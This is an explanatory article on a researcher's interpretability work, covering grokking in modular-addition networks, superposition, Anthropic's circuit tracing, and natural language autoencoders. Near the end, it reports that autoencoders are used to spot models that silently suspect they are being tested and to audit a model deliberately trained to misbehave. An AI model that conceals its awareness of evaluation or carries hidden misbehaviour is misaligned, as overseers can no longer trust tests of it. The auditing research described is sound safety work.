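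Gromov had already written down formulas for a network that adds with squared activations. That solution gives the waves random offsets and becomes more accurate as the network gets wider. The article added a version that needs only five neurons, spaced evenly so that the unwanted waves cancel exactly. It also added displays of the whole training process. The article credits William Merrill, Nikolaos Tsilivis and Aman Shukla with a four-neuron solution to the parity task, and thanks Nanda for help.

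Pearce had some earlier experience with sudden learning from a 2021 study of the chess program AlphaZero, which he wrote with seven others. Nanda and colleagues cite that study for its finding that AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts quickly, between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps.

### When and why grokking happens

The article explains that weight decay slowly favours the solution with smaller weights, which remains a standard explanation of grokking. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one that achieves more with smaller weights. This account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalized returns to memorizing when training continues on a smaller data set.

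But weight decay isn't always necessary. Nanda and colleagues never saw their networks grok without it or a similar constraint, though Gromov did with a different loss. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that the way computers round numbers helps explain the difference. Once every training answer is right, a network can keep lowering cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing among answers, by making all its scores larger. Eventually the right answer's score is so far ahead (about 16 is enough in common 32-bit arithmetic) that the computer rounds away the others' contribution to the loss. The loss then becomes exactly zero and learning stops.

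Weight decay holds the scores down. Prieto and colleagues replaced the step that causes the rounding errors, and networks grokked without any weight decay, even as their weights grew. When they blocked the updates that only enlarge the scores, the networks generalized quickly, without the delay. Pearce and colleagues also trained their networks with cross-entropy, so rounding errors may partly explain the memorizing corner of their grid, though nobody seems to have checked.

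Gning and Dohmatob (2026) proved in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* that grokking can occur without weight decay in a simple model inspired by the parity task. One weak input determines the answer, and many stronger inputs are noise. The model fits the noise quickly, but its weight on the useful input grows slowly. Making that input ten times weaker makes the delay before the model generalizes about ten times longer. Too much weight decay stops the model from reaching good test accuracy.

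When weight decay drives the change, it also seems to affect how quickly the change happens. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) derived a delay proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), where η is the step size, λ the weight decay and β the momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. Doubling the weight decay should therefore halve the delay, and the delays Kim measured in modular addition followed this rule. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved bounds on the delay for a linear model and showed that tuning the settings can lengthen or remove it.

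A network's size affects whether it memorizes or generalizes first. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on modular division and separately measured how long they took to memorize random answers. Small networks generalized right away, including some with enough capacity to memorize. Grokking began at roughly the size where memorizing became faster than generalizing, although the predicted size was typically about 48% too high. Song and Ye cite the article's built-in circle as an example of the right representation letting a network generalize immediately.

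The article's claim to a "solid understanding" of why the waves emerge looks too strong. According to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), earlier work had shown that waves can solve modular addition but had not fully explained why training finds them. One explanation, proposed by He and colleagues, is that each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between input and output grows fastest until it dominates. The waves also may not be pure cosines. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), networks that used max(0, x) as their activation function were more accurate with square waves as input weights, while cosines worked better with x².

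The delay may matter less than one would expect from the name "grokking". Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, changed only the scale of the initial weights, so that some networks grokked modular addition and others learned it steadily. Both kinds learned the same wave features. On a second task, classifying patterns from a model of magnetism, they found no sign of hidden progress before the jump, so the gradual build-up seen in addition may not be general.

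### Superposition and the LessWrong post

Pearce and Ghandeharioun (2023) introduced the article on the forum LessWrong on August 7, in a short post called *An interactive introduction to grokking and mechanistic interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability means trying to recover the steps of a network's computation, as they do for addition in the article. They wrote that it was worth continuing to try to scale this up to more complex models, then added, "I'm less sure extracting crisp explanations will be possible." The post doesn't indicate which of them "I" refers to, so this may not be Pearce's own view.

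The doubt extends beyond superposition, the obstacle researchers discussed most often. A feature is a pattern in a network's activations that corresponds to something a person can recognize, such as a wave of frequency 7 or, in a language model, a mention of a particular city. Superposition is the proposed tendency of networks to store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. The article cites *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper that Wattenberg co-wrote.

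Two neurons, for example, can represent three features if each feature is an arrow 120 degrees from the others. When only the first feature is active, reading along its arrow gives 1 and along either of the others gives −0.5, which max(0, x) turns into zero. When two features are active, the reading for each is only 0.5. The arrangement works as long as the features rarely occur together, but anyone looking at one neuron sees a blend of several features.

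Pearce and Ghandeharioun wrote that working out their generalizing network's method "wasn't trivial", even though the network had no superposition. They were surprised that the construction had taken so long to find, given how many people had studied the problem over the previous 18 months. They left open why groups of more than five neurons are lopsided, and why splitting the input matrix into two factors has a different effect from splitting the output matrix.

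The article is more hopeful and proposes training simpler networks with more built-in structure, using them to explain confusing parts of a larger one, and repeating the process. The researchers used the five-neuron circle to explain the 24-neuron network in this way. It helped that they already knew the rule for addition and could guess that a circle would suit it, whereas nobody can write down the rule in advance for most of what a language model does.

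## What has Pearce worked on at Anthropic?

Pearce moved from Google to Anthropic between August 2023, when the grokking article came out, and May 2024, when their name appeared on *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic paper that extracted features from a Claude model. Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity* lists Shan Carter, another former Times graphics editor, as an author but not Pearce, according to the reference list in Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. Pearce's absence doesn't narrow the date of the move, because staff don't sign every paper. Pearce was still at Anthropic on May 7, 2026, when a paper on turning activations into text listed them as an author. The author lists give affiliations but no job titles.

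Pearce was a core contributor to two papers that Anthropic published together in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method for following a language model's computation on a single prompt, and a companion paper applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. Carter is a co-author of both. *Circuit Tracing* has 27 authors and eight core contributors, and the "core contributor" label alone doesn't show which parts of the work were Pearce's.

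### A more readable copy of the model

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer uses that list and adds to it. Attention layers move information between tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers between them work on one token at a time, and superposition makes their neurons hard to interpret.

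Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs using features instead of neurons. For layer ℓ, with x as the list of numbers the layer reads, the features' activations are:

a(ℓ) = J(W · x(ℓ))

W holds the trained input weights, and J sets any value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder then estimates each MLP's output by adding up contributions from the features in that layer and all earlier ones:

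ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) · a(k), for k = 1 to ℓ

D(k→ℓ) holds the output weights from layer k to layer ℓ. Training reduces the gap between ŷ and the real output and penalizes active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, but only on the order of a hundred were active on any one token.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". For a small 18-layer research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's about half the time. The team tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy guesses did not inflate the result. Because the two models disagreed on about half of these tokens, the replacement model can't be trusted to explain a particular answer.

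### From a prompt to a graph

The team solved this by correcting the copy separately for each prompt. They ran the original model, recorded the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's, and added it back as a fixed error term. They also recorded the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the factors the model uses to rescale its numbers, and held both fixed. The corrected copy produces exactly the original's output on that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

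Holding these parts fixed makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple product:

effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The effects arriving at a feature add up to its input. One of the paper's examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Suppose a feature for the word "Digital" has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes an acronym with D in the right place. It contributes 1.5. If everything else contributes −0.3, the total is 1.2, and the second feature becomes active if 1.2 is above its threshold. (These numbers are invented.)

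An attribution graph draws the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likely outputs as nodes, with the effects as arrows between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the software prunes the graph. It takes the size of each effect, scales the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1, and puts the results in a matrix A. It then adds up the paths of every length:

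B = A + A² + A³ + …

A holds the direct effects, A² holds the effects along two-step paths, and so on. The default pruning setting keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 arrows. Pruning also discards some of the explanation. For another acronym prompt, the graph kept 236 nodes under a lenient setting and accounted for 87% of the input to the nodes that mattered, weighted by their influence. Under the default setting, it kept 55 nodes and accounted for 70%.

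Researchers use an interactive interface to study what remains. They can click a node to see what feeds into it and what it affects, look at text that activates the feature, and pin important nodes to a smaller diagram. They also group features that play the same role in a prompt, such as three that respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. They choose these groups by hand and write most of the labels themselves, because the team found human labels generally more reliable than automatic ones.

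### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The graph for "36+59=" shows Claude 3.5 Haiku working out the last digit and the rough size of the answer in parallel. On one path, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. Other paths use approximate values, such as "about 30" and "about 59", and lead to a feature for sums near 92. The model combines the two results to get 95.

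The feature for the pair of endings looks redundant. Why doesn't the network go straight from the two numbers to their sum? The reason is that a feature adds up its inputs before applying a threshold. Write its input for x + y as p(x) + q(y), leaving out a constant. Then:

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both brackets on the left must be above the threshold. At least one bracket on the right must then be above it too, so the feature would wrongly be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network therefore needs an intermediate step, which features for particular pairs of endings provide.

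Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by changing features inside the real model. When they reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit path collapsed, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which combines the original tens digit with the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The experiments therefore support two separate paths, but the explanation of which digits get added is less certain.

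The trained networks in the grokking article used one trigonometric method for the whole task. Claude 3.5 Haiku combines several methods to add, but the researchers could still check its features closely by plotting each one's response to every two-digit sum. The plots exposed mistakes. For example, the team had concluded from text examples alone that one feature represented sums ending in 5, when it actually represented the pair of endings 6 and 9. Researchers can't check a feature for, say, harmful requests against every possible case, so similar mistakes there would be much harder to catch.

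The companion paper also includes examples other than arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, its graph goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and the researchers could manipulate the Texas step. Before the model writes a line of rhyming verse, features for possible rhymes are already active and influence how it writes the line.

### What the graphs leave out

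The method's most serious gap comes from holding attention fixed. When a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph has an arrow from the first "Sally" to the answer, but doesn't show why the model looked back at that word. The same happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph connects option B to the answer "B" but omits the step where the model identifies 1945 as correct.

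Error terms are another problem. In a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the model's refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features, even when an answer depends on a feature having been switched off. Features can be too narrow as well. The team wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them.

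Some simplifications may also hide real steps. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, transcoders trained separately for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if that model amplifies the idea layer by layer.

In more general tests of the method's accuracy, the team found that the graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of switching features off in the real model. One layer after a change, the corrected copy and the real model responded fairly similarly, but the differences grew over later layers, so I would trust short stretches of a graph more than long ones.

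Anthropic estimated that reading the graphs takes a few hours of human effort per circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words.

Pearce is also an author of a follow-up on attention, by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention head, one of the units that move information between tokens, gives each earlier token a score for how relevant it is to the current one. Kamath and colleagues split that score into contributions from pairs of features:

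score = Σ aᵢ(current token) · Mᵢⱼ · aⱼ(earlier token) + other terms

M measures how strongly the head responds to each pair, and the other terms cover constants and errors. In the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from those heads' input at "Sally", the model gave generic aunt names instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended more to tokens with "correct answer" features. The researchers could not fully trace how the model computed those features, because error terms obscured the inputs.

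The team also used the method to study how the model answers whether a banana is yellow, and the result surprised them. Some heads responded to pairs that fit, such as banana and yellow, and others to pairs that clashed. The team found no clear sign that the model worked out a banana's colour and then compared it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in what these heads read was enough to change the answer from yes to no. The same heads seemed to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23, so checking a sum may use different mechanisms from calculating one.

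In this version, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with another kind of feature to separate the heads' contributions, but this meant effects passing through the MLPs were no longer simple products.

### The public tools

*Circuit Tracing* came with the code for its interface, but anyone who wanted to use the method still had to build much of the rest. On May 29, 2025, Anthropic (2025) released a library that generates attribution graphs for popular models with public weights. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme, led the project with Decode Research, the group behind the interpretability website Neuronpedia. Ameisen and Lindsey mentored the fellows.

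The library, circuit-tracer, uses "the same frontend used in the original papers", according to PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page. It also lets users test a graph by setting features to new values and seeing how the output changes. On Neuronpedia, a visitor can type a prompt and get a graph to share within a few seconds. Users had made almost 5,000 graphs by the time Neuronpedia wrote about the feature, which is a good sign of interest, though making a graph takes much less work than understanding one.

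### Turning activations into text

Attribution graphs are complicated diagrams that people still have to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives this difficulty as a reason for a different approach, which produces ordinary sentences. Pearce is one of 20 authors on the research paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), but not one of the three who share first authorship.

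A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models. The first, the verbalizer, receives a list of activations from the model under study and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activations. Their shared goal is to make this error small:

error = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the original list, V is the verbalizer and R is the reconstructor. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstructor should be less able to recover it.

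Both models start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the layer that supplied the activations. Without further training, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received activations in this form. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each set of activations. They then train the two together. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which makes descriptions that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

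The researchers score an NLA by the share of the variation in the activations that it recovers. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after learning from the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after joint training. An NLA that scores 0.7 still misses 30% of the variation.

### Using NLAs to audit Claude

Anthropic used NLAs while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. When it answered one prompt in Russian, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. The descriptions led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but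 left the responses in the original language. This is a strong example because the team could inspect the data instead of relying on the descriptions alone.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the rhyming example from the March 2025 work. At the end of a line about grabbing a carrot, the NLA's description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference between the two to the model's activations. When the intervention was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. It worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

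Another use is to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. NLA descriptions contained such suspicions more often for test transcripts than for real use, and less often when the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. Nobody can check what the model actually suspected, so comparisons between sets of transcripts are more reliable than any single description.

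In the most direct test of usefulness, automated agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with access to an NLA found the root cause more often than agents using the comparison methods, and they could do so without seeing the training data that had caused the problem. Earlier methods had needed that data.

The main danger is that a fluent description can be false. An NLA given a passage about a dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions. Training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, with no separate reward for truth, and another king from the same dynasty may help nearly as much as the correct one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims usually fit the text's general theme, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore look for recurring themes and check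 important conclusions with other methods.

The team released its training code and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for several open models, with an interactive version on Neuronpedia. Lin and Chanin (2026) introduced the collaboration in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on Neuronpedia's blog published ten days after the paper.
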